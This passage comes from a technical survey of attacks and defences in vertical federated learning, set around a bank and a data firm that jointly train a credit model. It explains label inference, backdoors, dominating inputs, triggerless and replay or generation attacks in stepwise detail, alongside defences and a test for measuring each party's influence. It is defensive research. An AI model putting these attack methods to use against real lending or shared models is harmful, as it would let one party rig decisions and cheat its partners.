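where CE is the cross-entropy, which grows as two labels differ. The first term makes the decoder recover the truth, and the second pushes the fake label away from it. The third spreads each fake label over several classes. The bank can do all this alone with randomly generated labels. The parties then train on the fake labels, and the bank decodes the predictions.

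The third term is there because swapping the two labels hides very little on its own. If every "repaid" becomes "defaulted" and vice versa, an attacker who knows one customer's true label can work out all the others.

Liu, Zou and colleagues compared the autoencoder with other defences on CIFAR-10, using the gradient search with batches of 2,048. The ranges cover different settings of λ₂.

| Defence | Labels recovered (%) | Main-task accuracy (%) |
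|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3 | 81.5 |
| Adding random noise to gradients | 14.4 | 46.9 |
| Dropping small gradient values | 87.4 | 18.2 |
| Sharing half of the gradient values | 17.7 | 59.2 |
| Rounding gradients to a few levels | 89.0 | 71.1 |
| Autoencoder | 24.7–29.7 | 80.3–80.6 |
| Autoencoder with rounding | 6.0–6.1 | 72.5–79.1 |

The autoencoder was the only defence that greatly reduced label recovery and kept the model nearly as accurate as before. It did little against an attacker with real labels, who can learn what the disguised outputs mean. Given 40 labels, passive model completion still recovered 64 to 66 per cent of labels, compared with 70 per cent without a defence. Adding rounding reduced this to between 28 and 54 per cent, but stronger protection made the model less accurate.

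A recovery rate below chance can still leak information about the labels. With ten classes, random guessing scores 10 per cent, so an attacker who scores 6 per cent has learned something about which labels to rule out. In a two-class loan model, an attacker who was wrong every time could reverse each guess and be right every time. The bank should therefore aim for a recovery rate near 50 per cent, the rate expected from random guessing.

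The autoencoder worked about as well as noise against the backdoor and reduced accuracy much less. It failed when λ₂ was zero, because a plain exchange of labels affects triggered and untriggered records alike. The results were similar when three passive parties attacked together, each with a one-pixel trigger.

### Secure multi-party computation

MPC can hide even the averaged gradients. In a common form, each party splits each of its numbers into random *shares* and sends one share to each of several servers. The table shows this for the bank's −1.2 and the firm's +0.5 from the earlier loan example. The example multiplies both numbers by 100, and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after dividing by 1,000. Negative numbers count down from 1,000, so −1.2 becomes −120, which is written as 880.

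| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's embedding | 412 | 733 | 735 | 880 |
| Firm's embedding | 305 | 918 | 827 | 50 |
| Each server's sum | 717 | 651 | 562 | 930 |

The total of 930 stands for −70, or −0.7, which is the correct sum. Each server received only random numbers. Servers can add shares on their own but must exchange messages to multiply them, which accounts for much of the overhead.

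How much MPC hides depends on how much of the system runs inside it. At one level described in the survey by Liu and colleagues, the parties see nothing during training and receive their finished bottom models afterward. This hides the gradients that the label search and the row-copying attack require, but the firm can still try model completion. At the strictest level, the trained models also stay split into shares and the system reveals only predictions, which limits how large and fast it can be. At both levels, the firm still supplies its own features.

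### Why a secure protocol accepts false inputs

A protocol with malicious security stays secure even when a party breaks the protocol's rules. In Hazay and Lindell (2010), *A Note on the Relation between the Definitions of Security*, a malicious adversary can follow any efficient strategy. The definition leaves out false data, however, so it does not cover everything a dishonest firm could do to a bank.

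Cryptographers define a protocol's security by comparing it with an imaginary arrangement called an *ideal functionality*, in which every party gives its input to an incorruptible referee. The referee computes the agreed function and returns the outputs. A real protocol is secure if an attacker who takes part in it can't achieve anything it couldn't achieve with the referee.

Suppose an applicant pays the firm, and the firm gives the referee +5 instead of its honest embedding of +0.5. The referee adds the bank's −1.2 to get 3.8 and correctly returns a repayment probability of 0.98, instead of the 0.33 that the honest embedding would have produced. This is called *input substitution*. The referee sees only the submitted numbers, so it can't compare them with the applicant's real payment history. Because the firm could do this even in the ideal arrangement, it doesn't count as an attack under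 the definition, and no proof of malicious security rules it out.

If the bottom model also runs inside the protocol, the firm has to submit features instead of an embedding. It can no longer choose +5 directly and must look for false features that produce a high score. This restricts the attacker, but the protocol still accepts false features.

Malicious security stops the firm from altering calculations inside the protocol. If the protocol covers the whole backward pass, including the updates to the bottom model, the firm cannot copy one customer's gradient over another's and would have to use false training features to plant a backdoor. The firm can still usually abort by switching off its machine, leaving the bank without a prediction. A weaker standard, *covert security*, guarantees that honest parties will probably catch a cheat. That may be enough between companies with a contract,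 but it too applies only to departures from the protocol.

### Differential privacy

PSI, HE and MPC control who sees the data during a calculation. Differential privacy limits what the result reveals about any one person. Let M be a randomised training procedure, and let D and D′ be datasets that differ in one person's record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

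Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, a result that has a 10 per cent chance without a customer's record has at most about a 27 per cent chance with it. Anyone who sees the result therefore learns little about whether that customer took part.

In training, the usual method starts by shortening, or *clipping*, each record's gradient g to a maximum length γ:

g / max(1, ‖g‖/γ)

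For example, the gradient (−0.8, 0.7, 0.1) has a length of 1.07. With a limit of 0.5, clipping scales it down to (−0.37, 0.33, 0.05). The system then sums the clipped gradients and adds random noise in proportion to γ.

Clipping limits how far one record can move the model in one training step, so it can weaken poisoned records. It does not limit how many records the firm falsifies or what the firm sends at prediction time. If the firm is supposed to add the noise itself, it can leave the noise out. Noise strong enough to weaken an attack also makes the model less accurate. In experiments by Liu, Zou and colleagues, more noise weakened the backdoor but caused a large drop in main-task accuracy.

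### What recent protocols assume

The survey by Liu and colleagues compares about twenty cryptographic designs for VFL. Its table lists all but one as assuming semi-honest parties, and the exception protects neural networks of only one or two layers. The survey adds that Pivot, a tree system, also has protocols for malicious parties. It concludes that cryptography is generally ineffective against backdoors, because it preserves the result of the calculation, including any backdoor the attacker has trained into the model.

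Newer designs mostly make the same assumption. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* (Jin, Rachuri and colleagues, 2026) combines MPC with differential privacy. In the simplest version, the parties' bottom models stay fixed. Each party computes its embeddings once and splits them into shares for three servers, which train the top model on the shares, clipping the gradients and adding noise. Only the top model runs under MPC, which makes the design fast enough for large bottom models. The firm receives no gradients that it could copy.

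The design assumes that at most one server is dishonest and that it still follows the protocol. Jin and colleagues argue that organisations in such a project would lose more in reputation and legal costs than they could gain by cheating. They add that replacing the MPC building blocks with maliciously secure ones would give security against active attacks. This would protect the servers' calculations but would not check the firm's embeddings, which the firm computes on its own machines. The design assumes throughout that data holders are semi-honest.

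Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VAFL*, also keep the bottom models fixed, but they calculate the top model in one step instead of training it. With X for all the parties' embeddings and Y for the labels, the weights are

W = (XᵀX + γI)⁻¹XᵀY

where γ is here a constant that keeps the weights small and I is the identity matrix. An agent holds the Paillier key and works on masked values. Huang and colleagues prove that the result equals what a central computer would calculate from the same embeddings. False embeddings would therefore produce exactly the weights that fit the false data. The paper explicitly excludes active deviations from its threat model, and keeping labels secret is not one of its aims. *VIRGOS* (2025), a two-party protocol for data about networks such as links between accounts, likewise proves security only against semi-honest parties.

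Protecting against malicious parties requires extra communication, but researchers have reduced the amount. *The Communication-Friendly Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning against Malicious Adversaries* (2024) reports that a series of improvements cut the communication needed for one multiplication among three parties to six ring elements (fixed-size numbers). The parties can send three of the six before the real data arrive.

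In the bank's case, suppose each element is 64 bits and the top model turns 64 numbers into two scores. That takes 128 multiplications per customer, or about 184 megabytes of messages for one pass over 30,000 customers. A bottom model with 10 million multiplications would need 480 megabytes for each customer. These are upper estimates, because protocols can compute long sums of products with less communication, but they show why designers keep large bottom models outside MPC.

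The figure of six elements also assumes an honest majority, meaning that at most one of the three computing parties cheats. A bank and a malicious firm on their own have no honest majority, so they would have to bring in independent servers or use a protocol that tolerates a dishonest majority. *The Communication-Friendly Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning against Malicious Adversaries* also mentions two-party protocols, beginning with MUSE, that fix in advance which party may be malicious. These seem to suit an honest bank with a suspect partner.

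### Secrecy against inspection

Encryption can make a dishonest party harder to catch. In the system that Liu, Zou and colleagues attacked, the firm could send random numbers in place of some embeddings. A bank that could read the embeddings might notice that the fake ones looked nothing like the others, but with HE it sees only ciphertexts, which always look random. Unless the bank can run the screening under encryption, it has to choose between screening the embeddings and keeping them encrypted.

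In principle, the MPC servers can calculate the squared distance between an embedding and the centre of past embeddings and reveal only whether it is below a limit. If the centre is (0.4, 1.0), an embedding of (0.5, 1.2) has a squared distance of 0.05, while (5, 1.2) has one of 21.2. With a limit of 1, the bank learns only that the first passed and the second failed. The servers could also clip embeddings the way Jin and colleagues clip gradients.

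The scheme in *Secure weighted aggregation for VFL with malicious passive parties* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates a maximum tolerance distance to filter out poisoned embeddings, and adjusts the parties' weights so that the filter still works when some classes are rare. It also keeps the embeddings secret with masks and symmetric HE, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts. Its reported accuracy is about 5 to 10 per cent higher than in recent related work. This is useful evidence that the scheme helps against an attacker who wants to disrupt training, but it doesn't show whether the scheme stops backdoors, which can succeed without reducing accuracy.

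A distance filter can reject only embeddings that look unusual. If the firm sends a reliable borrower's real embedding, the filter will accept it, whether or not the bank can read it. To confirm that an embedding came from the agreed bottom model, the bank would need another check, such as a zero-knowledge proof or trusted hardware, and even these do not show that the features were true.

| Protection | What it hides | Does it stop departures from the protocol? | Does it stop false inputs? | Can the bank screen embeddings? |
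|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | Customers who are not on both lists | Only in maliciously secure versions | No, a party can list people it does not serve | Not affected |
| HE | Embeddings and single-customer gradients, from anyone without the key | No, a party can edit or copy ciphertexts | No | Only if it holds the key |
| MPC, semi-honest | Everything calculated inside the protocol | No | No | Only with a check inside the protocol |
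| MPC, malicious | Everything calculated inside the protocol | Yes, inside the protocol, though a party can usually abort | No | Only with a check inside the protocol |
| Differential privacy | Whether one person's record took part | No | No, but clipping limits each record's effect on training | Yes, if it can read them |
| Label autoencoder | Labels, from an attacker with no labelled records | No, but it weakens gradient replacement | No | Not affected |
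| Distance filter with HE | Embeddings | No | Only those that look unusual | Yes, through the filter |

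## Measuring how far one party can dominate a prediction

A firm that was honest during training can still submit a false number for a single loan application, and the encryption described above would not stop that number from reaching the top model. The harm depends on how much one party's submission can change the prediction, which the bank can measure before it starts lending. In the worst case, the firm's submission *dominates*, meaning it determines the prediction regardless of the bank's data.

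### Dominance in the summed model

In the summed credit model, the sigmoid turns the total z₁ + z₂ into a repayment probability. Suppose the bank's contribution z₁ always lies between −3 and 3, and the firm wants a probability of at least 0.95 for an applicant who has paid it. That requires a total of ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94. To be certain of reaching it, the firm must also cancel out the bank's lowest possible score:

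z₂ ≥ 2.94 + 3 = 5.94

If the firm submits 5.95, the probability is 0.95 for the applicant the bank rates worst and 0.9999 for the one it rates best. The firm needs no labels, gradients or predictions to do this. It doesn't need to know the exact range either, because it could send a much larger value, such as 50.

The bank can clip the firm's output to between −2 and 2. This removes total dominance, since the worst-rated applicant now gets a total of at most −1, or a probability of 0.27. But the firm can still raise the applicant from the earlier example, whom the bank rates at −1.2, to a total of 0.8. That gives a probability of 0.69, compared with 0.33 when the firm is honest. If the bank lends to anyone above 0.5, the firm can get this applicant approved.

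| Highest output allowed to the firm | Highest probability for the applicant rated −1.2 | Bank ratings the firm can turn into approvals, cut-off 0.5 | The same, cut-off 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.95 | 0.99 | All | All |
| 3 | 0.86 | Above −3 | Above −1.61 |
| 2 | 0.69 | Above −2 | Above −0.61 |
| 1 | 0.45 | Above −1 | Above 0.39 |

A limit of 1 would prevent the firm from overturning this applicant's refusal, but it would also stop an honest firm from reporting strong evidence that someone is reliable. A higher cut-off would also help, but the bank would refuse more good borrowers. With a limit of 2, the model would pass a test that checks only for dominance, even though the firm could still decide every case that the bank rates between −2 and 2.

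### Adversarial dominating inputs

Pang and colleagues studied dominance in more complicated models. They call a submission x₂* an *adversarial dominating input* if the model's output hardly varies as the other party's data change:

Var over x₁ of f(x₁, x₂*) ≤ ε

Here f is the score for the target class, x₁ ranges over the other party's normal inputs, and ε is a small number. In the credit model, if the bank rates one applicant −3 and another 3, and the firm honestly sends 0.5 for both, their probabilities are 0.08 and 0.97, with a variance of 0.2. If the firm sends 5.95 for both instead, the variance falls to 0.0006.

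Such an input provably exists for any positive ε in logistic regression and in one kind of neural network. The proof approximates the other party's data with a mixture of bell curves, and assumes that the attacker's input is unbounded and has a non-zero weight in the model. The attacker can then push the total so far along the sigmoid that the curve is flat and the other party's data make no difference.

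The neural-network result treats the embeddings as the inputs and applies only to a top model with a single layer followed by ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The attacker makes the total so negative that the output is always zero. This holds one class's score at zero, but doesn't by itself show that the attacker can force any class it chooses. A second proof covers inputs within fixed limits, but only if those limits satisfy a further condition, which the credit model with a limit of 2 fails.

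### Finding a dominating input

The attack starts from a normal input and a set of 20 records of the other party's features. For each record, the attacker looks for a small change δ to its own input that minimises

α · (influence of the other party) + β · (loss for the target class) + γ · (size of δ)

where α, β and γ are weights. The first term measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in the other party's features. The attacker adds each change to a running total and moves on to the next record. In the *bounded* version, the total change to a feature cannot exceed that feature's variance in normal data, and in the *unbounded* version the attacker drops both this limit and the last term.

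The attacker doesn't have the other party's model, so it estimates the first term by comparing the prediction for a record with the prediction for a slightly altered copy. Both versions must therefore pass through the other party's system, and the attacker must see the predictions. Pang and colleagues suggest that a few cooperating users could arrange this by giving the firm their data, then changing their details at the bank or opening second accounts with the altered details. The researchers acknowledge that a bank might notice if it investigated its input data closely.

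Twenty records are enough because the changes for different records point in similar directions. When the experimenters rebuilt the changes using only the five most important directions, the resulting inputs still controlled the prediction for more than 80 per cent of the other party's records on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and for nearly all on CIFAR-10.

Under the loan threat model, the firm sees no posteriors, so it couldn't run the attack in this form. The cooperating users could tell the firm whether the bank approved them, but a yes-or-no decision would rarely reflect the small differences the method relies on.

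### Results for each system

Because nobody can test every possible input, the experiments count an input as dominating if the model predicts the target class for at least 95 per cent of the other party's test records. The table gives the percentage of the attacker's inputs that met this criterion before and after the attack. In most datasets, the features were split evenly or nearly evenly between the two parties. The attacker could not see inside the other party's model.

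| Dataset | Joint model | Untouched | Bounded attack | Unbounded attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit (card defaults) | Logistic regression | 25.0 | 54.1 | 99.0 |
| Vehicle (vehicle shapes) | Logistic regression | 0.9 | 87.1 | 96.4 |
| NUS-WIDE (pictures and text tags) | Neural network | 0.0 | 40.0 | 45.2 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Neural network | 0.9 | 33.9 | 78.8 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | Neural network | 2.6 | 91.3 | 97.7 |
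| VQA v2.0 (questions about pictures) | Neural network | 0.8 | 10.9 | 41.5 |

For VQA v2.0, an image had to control the answers to all the questions about it, usually three to ten. With a 99 per cent threshold on the other datasets, the bounded attack became much weaker on MNIST (4.9 per cent) and CIFAR-10 (43.8 per cent).

Credit is the closest of these datasets to the loan example, and its baseline is unusually high. A quarter of the unmodified inputs already counted as dominating. Pang and colleagues regard these as false positives, because with only two classes, many inputs give the same answer whoever supplies the other half. Random inputs, drawn evenly from the range of normal values, succeeded 52.7 per cent of the time. The bounded attack succeeded 54.1 per cent of the time, so this dataset provides little evidence that optimisation helps an attacker who stays within normal limits.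 It provides better evidence that a credit model can be easy to control with crude methods.

The attack also worked without the 20 records if the attacker knew the range of the other party's features and made up records within that range. The success rate barely changed on Credit, but fell to 15.5 per cent on MNIST and 69.3 per cent on CIFAR-10. The attack failed when the attacker had no information about the other party's data.

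Ordinary robustness tests can miss dominance, as a comparison with *universal perturbations* shows. A universal perturbation is one fixed change that makes a model misclassify many different images. On MNIST, such changes fooled the joint model about 90 per cent of the time. But when the attacker applied them to its own half of the image, none of its inputs controlled the prediction for 95 per cent of the other party's records, and only 0.21 per cent did so for 90 per cent of the records. With the bounded attack, 33.9 per cent of inputs reached the 95 per cent threshold. Universal perturbations are usually designed to cause any wrong answer and may alter the whole image, while a VFL attacker wants a particular answer and controls only its own features.

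### The effect of feature share

An honest party can also dominate if it holds too many of the features. Pang and colleagues split the 28 columns of each MNIST image between two parties in different proportions and tested the first party's unmodified inputs.

| Columns held, first party / second party | Untouched inputs that dominate (%) | Main-task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 / 14 | 0.9 | 97.8 |
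| 16 / 12 | 5.8 | 98.0 |
| 18 / 10 | 50.4 | 98.2 |
| 19 / 9 | 72.4 | 97.6 |

Accuracy stays almost the same throughout, so the bank can't rely on it as a warning. In the last row, the smaller party has fewer than half as many columns as the larger, as in most of the database pairs that Wu and colleagues examined. The number of columns is only a rough guide for a bank, however, because a single column with a customer's missed payments may matter more than 30 columns of shopping data.

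Adding parties reduces each one's share of influence over the prediction. In another test, the attacker could read the gradients of the other parties' models and made only bounded changes. Increasing the number of parties from two to five cut its success rate from 34.5 to 3.2 per cent on MNIST and from 98.9 to 49.3 per cent on CIFAR-10.

### Fuzzing a system before an attacker does

To let developers find dominating inputs without recruiting customers and collecting their data, the paper adapts *fuzzing*, a software testing method that repeatedly alters inputs and keeps those that come closer to causing a failure. All the parties have to cooperate in the fuzzing.

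One party plays the attacker and alters one of its inputs. The others run their 20 test records against it without revealing them, and each reports a single number between 0 and 1 for how much its own data influenced the predictions. If the numbers fall, the tester keeps the altered input and refines it. If all 20 predictions match the target class, the tester records the input as dominating. The reported numbers leak a little information about the private records. Pang and colleagues consider this a low risk in practice but do not prove it safe.

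| Dataset | Found at 95% threshold | Found at 99% threshold | Starting inputs | Hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 235 | 136 | 500 | 2 |
| Vehicle | 392 | 157 | 500 | 2 |
| NUS-WIDE | 176 | 98 | 1,000 | 12 |
| MNIST | 113 | 86 | 1,000 | 12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 773 | 61 | 1,000 | 12 |
| VQA v2.0 | – | 93 | 1,000 | 12 |

These add up to 2,320 inputs in 92 hours. The total shows that such inputs are easy to find, but it can't be used to rank systems by risk, because it combines counts made at two different thresholds and depends on how long each run lasted.

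Developers can use the results to repair a model by training it further on the known dominating inputs. This stopped 64 per cent of those inputs from working on MNIST and 94 per cent on CIFAR-10, and accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. But the repair works by giving the other parties more influence, and one of them may be the next attacker. *Adversarial training*, which trains a model to resist ordinary misleading inputs, gave little protection and coincided with a higher attack success rate on Credit.

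### Stealing the reward for a prediction

Dominance can also raise the firm's fee if a scheme pays each party for every prediction in proportion to how much its data mattered. One way to measure how much a party's data mattered is to replace its contribution with a neutral value and see how far the prediction moves. The table shows the results for the applicant rated −1.2, with zero as the neutral value.

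| | Firm honestly sends 0.5 | Firm sends 5.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment probability | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Change when the firm's number becomes 0 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Change when the bank's number becomes 0 | 0.29 | 0.006 |
| Firm's share of the reward | 26% | 99% |

The formula rewards influence on the prediction whether or not the data are true, so it rewards the false number. If several passive parties divide a fixed sum, the cheating party's gain comes out of the honest parties' shares.

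The VFL software that Pang and colleagues tested had no payment module, so they estimated rewards from how strongly the output responds to each party's features. On five datasets, the attacker's share rose from about 43–50 per cent to 75–86 per cent. On VQA v2.0 it rose only from 28 to 35 per cent, but they consider this measure unsuitable for comparing pictures with questions. When they replaced the data instead, the attacker's share rose from 51 to 100 per cent.

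The estimates for Credit and Vehicle are hard to explain from the description of the method. In logistic regression, the prediction's response to a feature is p(1 − p) times that feature's weight. The factor p(1 − p) is the same for both parties and cancels out of their shares, so honest and false inputs should earn the same. The reported increase presumably comes from a further step in the calculation. A bank that plans to pay by influence should therefore test its own formula with false inputs before agreeing to it.

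### PGAC: no predictions and no helpers

PGAC, an attack from *Generic Adversarial Attack Framework Against Vertical Federated Learning* (2025), requires labelled images from another source, but not the model's predictions or other parties' records. For example, the joint model might classify webcam pictures of office equipment while the attacker has product photographs from Amazon. The attacker's images must cover every class in the joint model but may include other classes, and the attacker doesn't need to know which ones overlap.

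The attacker first builds a *proxy*, its own imitation of the top model. It trains a network to produce similar embeddings for product photographs and webcam pictures, so that the labels on the photographs become useful for the webcam pictures. It gives less weight to classes that seem absent from the joint task. The attacker also trains the proxy to produce gradients similar to those the active party sent during training.

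Next, the attacker makes substitutes for the other party's inputs. It finds the regions of its own images that matter most for classification and creates copies that emphasise those regions at different strengths. It then searches for a dominating input much as Pang and colleagues do, but uses the proxy and the substitutes. If both are realistic enough, the input also works on the real system.

When two parties each held half of every image, PGAC obtained the target class in 95.6 per cent of predictions on Office-31, 93.8 per cent on ImageNet-Caltech and 89.4 per cent on DomainNet. An attacker with real training and test data did slightly better, at 99.9, 97.7 and 92.9 per cent. These figures are percentages of individual predictions, whereas Pang and colleagues report the percentage of inputs that control at least 95 per cent of predictions. Their bounded attack succeeded in 98.2 per cent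 of individual predictions on CIFAR-10 and 85.8 per cent on MNIST.

*Generic Adversarial Attack Framework Against Vertical Federated Learning* also reports about 63 per cent for Pang and colleagues' method and between 62 and 68 per cent for Qiu and colleagues' method. For this comparison, both methods had to use images from the other source instead of the data they normally require. The result shows how much these attacks depend on that data, but not that they would do worse than PGAC if they had it.

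PGAC still succeeded in 85 per cent of predictions with 32 other passive parties, when the attacker held only about 1.5 per cent of the features. This is surprising after the steep decline with five parties on MNIST, and other researchers need to confirm it. For the loan system, PGAC is mainly a warning about what an attacker can do without predictions. All its tests used images, and it makes substitutes by picking out regions of a picture, which has no obvious equivalent for incomes and bills. Encrypting the gradients would also remove one of the signals the proxy learns from.

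### The triggerless attack

The simplest of the three attacks is probably the most serious for the bank. *Is the Trigger Essential?* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) argues that an attacker who takes part in every prediction doesn't need to plant a backdoor during training. The attacking firm trains honestly, keeps its embeddings from the last round and obtains one labelled record for each class. It then groups the embeddings into clusters, uses the labelled records to identify the class each cluster represents, and averages the embeddings in the target cluster.

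The firm then multiplies this average by an amplification factor, adds a little random noise so that its submissions differ, and sends the result for any applicant it wants approved. Suppose the firm's average output for borrowers who repaid is 1.5. Sending 1.5 unchanged would give the applicant rated −1.2 a probability of 0.57. With a factor of 4, the firm sends 6, which is enough to dominate the unclipped credit model.

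The main tests used three or four passive parties, one of them dishonest, and an active party with labels but no features. The model predicted the attacker's target class for 94 per cent of the altered records on MNIST, 86 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, 85 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 89 per cent on CINIC-10. Results on the last three datasets varied by around 10 percentage points between runs. The attack doesn't seem to need accurate label inference, since the attacker inferred the right class for only about 21 per cent of CIFAR-10 records.

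The 100 per cent success rate on Criteo, the advertising dataset, is weak evidence of the attack's strength. All three older backdoor attacks in the comparison also scored over 99.8 per cent there, which suggests that the model was already heavily biased towards the target class. On the other datasets, the older attacks scored 12 per cent or less in the same multi-party setting, though they had worked much better with two parties.

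The triggerless attack weakened as the number of passive parties grew, but its success rate on CINIC-10 was still 54 per cent with 32 passive parties, compared with 78 per cent with eight. The rate was 100 per cent with a single passive party, but that result is trivial because the active party had no features and the attacker supplied the model's entire input.

Defences that look for tampering in training had little effect because the attack does not tamper with training. Liu, Lou and colleagues therefore tried a check at prediction time. Once training has settled, the active party records the length of each party's longest embedding, then replaces any longer embedding it receives during prediction. For an embedding of (3, 4), the length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The check cut the attack's success rate to 0.1 per cent on MNIST and 7 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, but left it at 36 per cent on CIFAR-10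 and 63 per cent on CINIC-10. Honest embeddings vary more in length on the harder datasets, so an amplified one can stay within the limit.

The table shows what each attacker needs beyond its own features and a normal part in training.

| Attack | Model's predictions | Other parties' data | Labelled data | Would the loan threat model allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | Yes | 20 records, or the range of each feature | None | No, the firm sees no posteriors |
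| PGAC | No | None | Images from another source | Perhaps, but nobody has shown that it works on such data |
| Triggerless | No | None | One record per class | Yes |

### Boosted trees

The experiments above did not test boosted trees. Pang and colleagues discuss them only briefly and leave tests to future work. They note that a dishonest party knows its own questions in each tree and can answer them to steer a record towards the leaf it wants. But it cannot influence records that never reach one of its questions.

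In the system of Cheng and colleagues, this lets the bank calculate the worst case exactly. The bank knows the value of every leaf and which party owns each question. For a given applicant, it answers its own questions truthfully and marks every leaf the firm could reach. Suppose a model has three trees. In the first, the firm can choose between leaves worth −0.5 and 0.4. In the second, the applicant's path reaches none of the firm's questions and ends at −0.2. In the third, the firm can choose between −0.3 and 0.1.

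lowest total = −0.5 − 0.2 − 0.3 = −1.0
highest total = 0.4 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3

If the model starts from a total of zero, the firm can set this applicant's repayment probability to one of four values from 0.27 to 0.57. This built-in limit may still give the firm a lot of influence, because with hundreds of trees, many small choices can together determine the decision.

### Measuring influence before deployment

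The bank can combine these methods into one test and apply it to each party in turn, including itself.

1. **Record the normal decisions.** Take, say, 1,000 past applicants whom the model has not seen, run them with honest inputs and note the approval rate, which is the baseline for the later steps.

2. **Swap records.** Hold one of the firm's embeddings fixed and combine it with the bank's embeddings for all 1,000 applicants. Count the approvals and calculate the variance of the probability, then repeat with 200 of the firm's other embeddings. A low variance means that the embedding leaves the bank's data little say. If the bank can read the embeddings, it can do all this alone.

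3. **Calculate the worst case.** For a summed model, set the firm's output to its highest and lowest permitted values. For trees, add up the best and worst leaves the firm can reach. For a neural network, use the top model's gradients to search for the permitted embedding that changes the most decisions. Only the first two give a guaranteed limit, because a search can miss a stronger embedding.

4. **Try cheap attacks.** Send random values from the normal range, then the average embedding of approved applicants multiplied by 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the firm will cooperate, add a fuzzing run to find false features that would produce similar results. Compare every result with the approval rate from step 1.

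5. **Count the decisions each party could change.** Suppose the model refuses 200 of the 1,000 applicants, and the bank rates 150 of these above −2. With a limit of 2 and a cut-off of 0.5, the firm could get 75 per cent of the refused applicants approved. This worst-case figure also covers replayed and artificially generated embeddings, provided that they stay within the limit.

6. **Change the design and measure again.** The bank can lower the limit, raise the cut-off, give the firm's features less weight or send applicants whose outcome depends on the firm to a loan officer. It should record main-task accuracy alongside the count from step 5, and repeat the test after every retraining, because new weights can change each party's influence.

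## Hijacking predictions by replaying or generating embeddings

A bank that has calculated how many decisions its partner could change also needs to know how easily the partner could find embeddings that change them. In the summed credit model, any large number will work. In a neural network, a large number may push an applicant into a class the attacker didn't intend, so the attacker has to search for an embedding that works. Qiu and colleagues describe two ways of searching. The *replay attack* reuses the embedding of a real record, and the *generation attack* builds a new one. The attacker can strengthen both attacks by tampering with training first.

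Qiu and colleagues posted their paper in December 2022 and last revised it in February 2024, so its success rates are older than its May 2026 journal publication suggests.

### Replaying a real embedding

The firm looks for records that the joint model assigns to the target class with high confidence, for example above 0.9, and stores the embeddings it had sent for them. When an applicant pays for approval, the firm sends a stored embedding instead of the applicant's own.

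Suppose the firm's embedding for a very reliable borrower was +1.6. For the applicant whom the bank rates at −1.2, the firm sends this +1.6 instead of the applicant's real embedding, +0.5. The total rises from −0.7 to 0.4 and the repayment probability from 0.33 to 0.60, so the applicant qualifies for a loan if the cut-off is 0.5.

The firm behaves honestly until it uses the stored embedding, and even that embedding came from the agreed bottom model and a real customer's data. Qiu and colleagues therefore expect replay to be difficult to detect, even if someone checks that the data are authentic. But the firm can only replay embeddings that real records produce. With a cut-off of 0.8, it would have to send about +2.6, and it may have no borrower who scores that high. The model's confidence in a borrower may also come mostly from the bank's data, in which case replaying the firm's embedding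 for that borrower will do little to change the prediction for another.

### Generating a stronger embedding

The generation attack treats the search as an optimisation problem. For an embedding v and a target class t, the attacker tries to minimise

ℓ(v) = (highest probability among the other classes) − (probability of t)

This number lies between −1 and 1, and it is negative when the model predicts the target class. Without the top model, the firm can't calculate exact gradients, so it estimates the slope from pairs of predictions. For the i-th number in the embedding, the estimate is

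gᵢ ≈ [ ℓ(v + h·eᵢ) − ℓ(v − h·eᵢ) ] / 2h

where h is a small constant, 0.01 in the experiments, and eᵢ means that only the i-th number changes. Suppose the first number is currently 0.40 and the target class is "repaid". The firm submits two versions of the embedding for the same customer and reads the posteriors:

| First number | Probability of "repaid" | Probability of "defaulted" | ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|
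| 0.41 | 0.302 | 0.698 | 0.396 |
| 0.39 | 0.298 | 0.702 | 0.404 |

The slope is (0.396 − 0.404) / 0.02 = −0.4. The attacker subtracts the slope from the current value, which raises the first number from 0.40 to 0.80. It then repeats this with another randomly chosen customer and position. If a slope is very small, the attacker enlarges it to around 0.1 so the search keeps moving.

The attack also needs precise posteriors. If the bank rounded them to two decimal places, both queries would return 0.30 and 0.70, and the estimated slope would be zero. The firm could try a larger h, but the estimate would be less accurate.

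A borrower can usually apply only once in a given period, so the firm has to prepare the embedding in advance. Qiu and colleagues considered it too difficult to find one embedding that works for everybody, so their attacker prepares a separate one for each pair of original and target classes, using records that the model confidently assigns to the original class. A system with ten classes has 90 such pairs, but in a loan model only the change from "defaulted" to "repaid" matters.

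The search starts with an embedding of zeros and runs for 300 iterations. Each takes two queries, so the attacker needs 600 predictions. In the experiments, each party's embedding had 16 numbers, so the attacker adjusted each number about 19 times.

### Making the top model more sensitive

If the firm holds few features, the top model may give its embeddings too little weight for any of them to change the prediction. The optional *poisoning phase* is meant to increase that weight. The firm draws a list of random numbers, r, and adds it to the embeddings of training records it knows belong to the target class. If r is (0.9, −1.3) and a reliable borrower's honest embedding is (0.2, 0.5), the firm sends (1.1, −0.8).

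The labels of these records are correct, and the firm doesn't change the gradients. Because the same pattern appears for several borrowers who repaid, the top model learns to associate it with repayment. After training, the generation attack starts its search from r instead of zeros. In the replay attack, the firm adds r to its candidate embeddings before choosing the best ones.

### Working without posteriors

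An attacker that cannot see the posteriors can approximate them if it knows some labels from every class. It trains a *surrogate*, a small model that predicts the class from the firm's embeddings alone. To make a few labels go further, it uses *mix-up*, which blends pairs of labelled records into new ones:

x_new = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂ and y_new = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

With λ = 0.7, mixing an embedding of 2.0 from a borrower who repaid with one of −1.0 from a borrower who defaulted gives a new embedding of 1.1, labelled 70 per cent "repaid".

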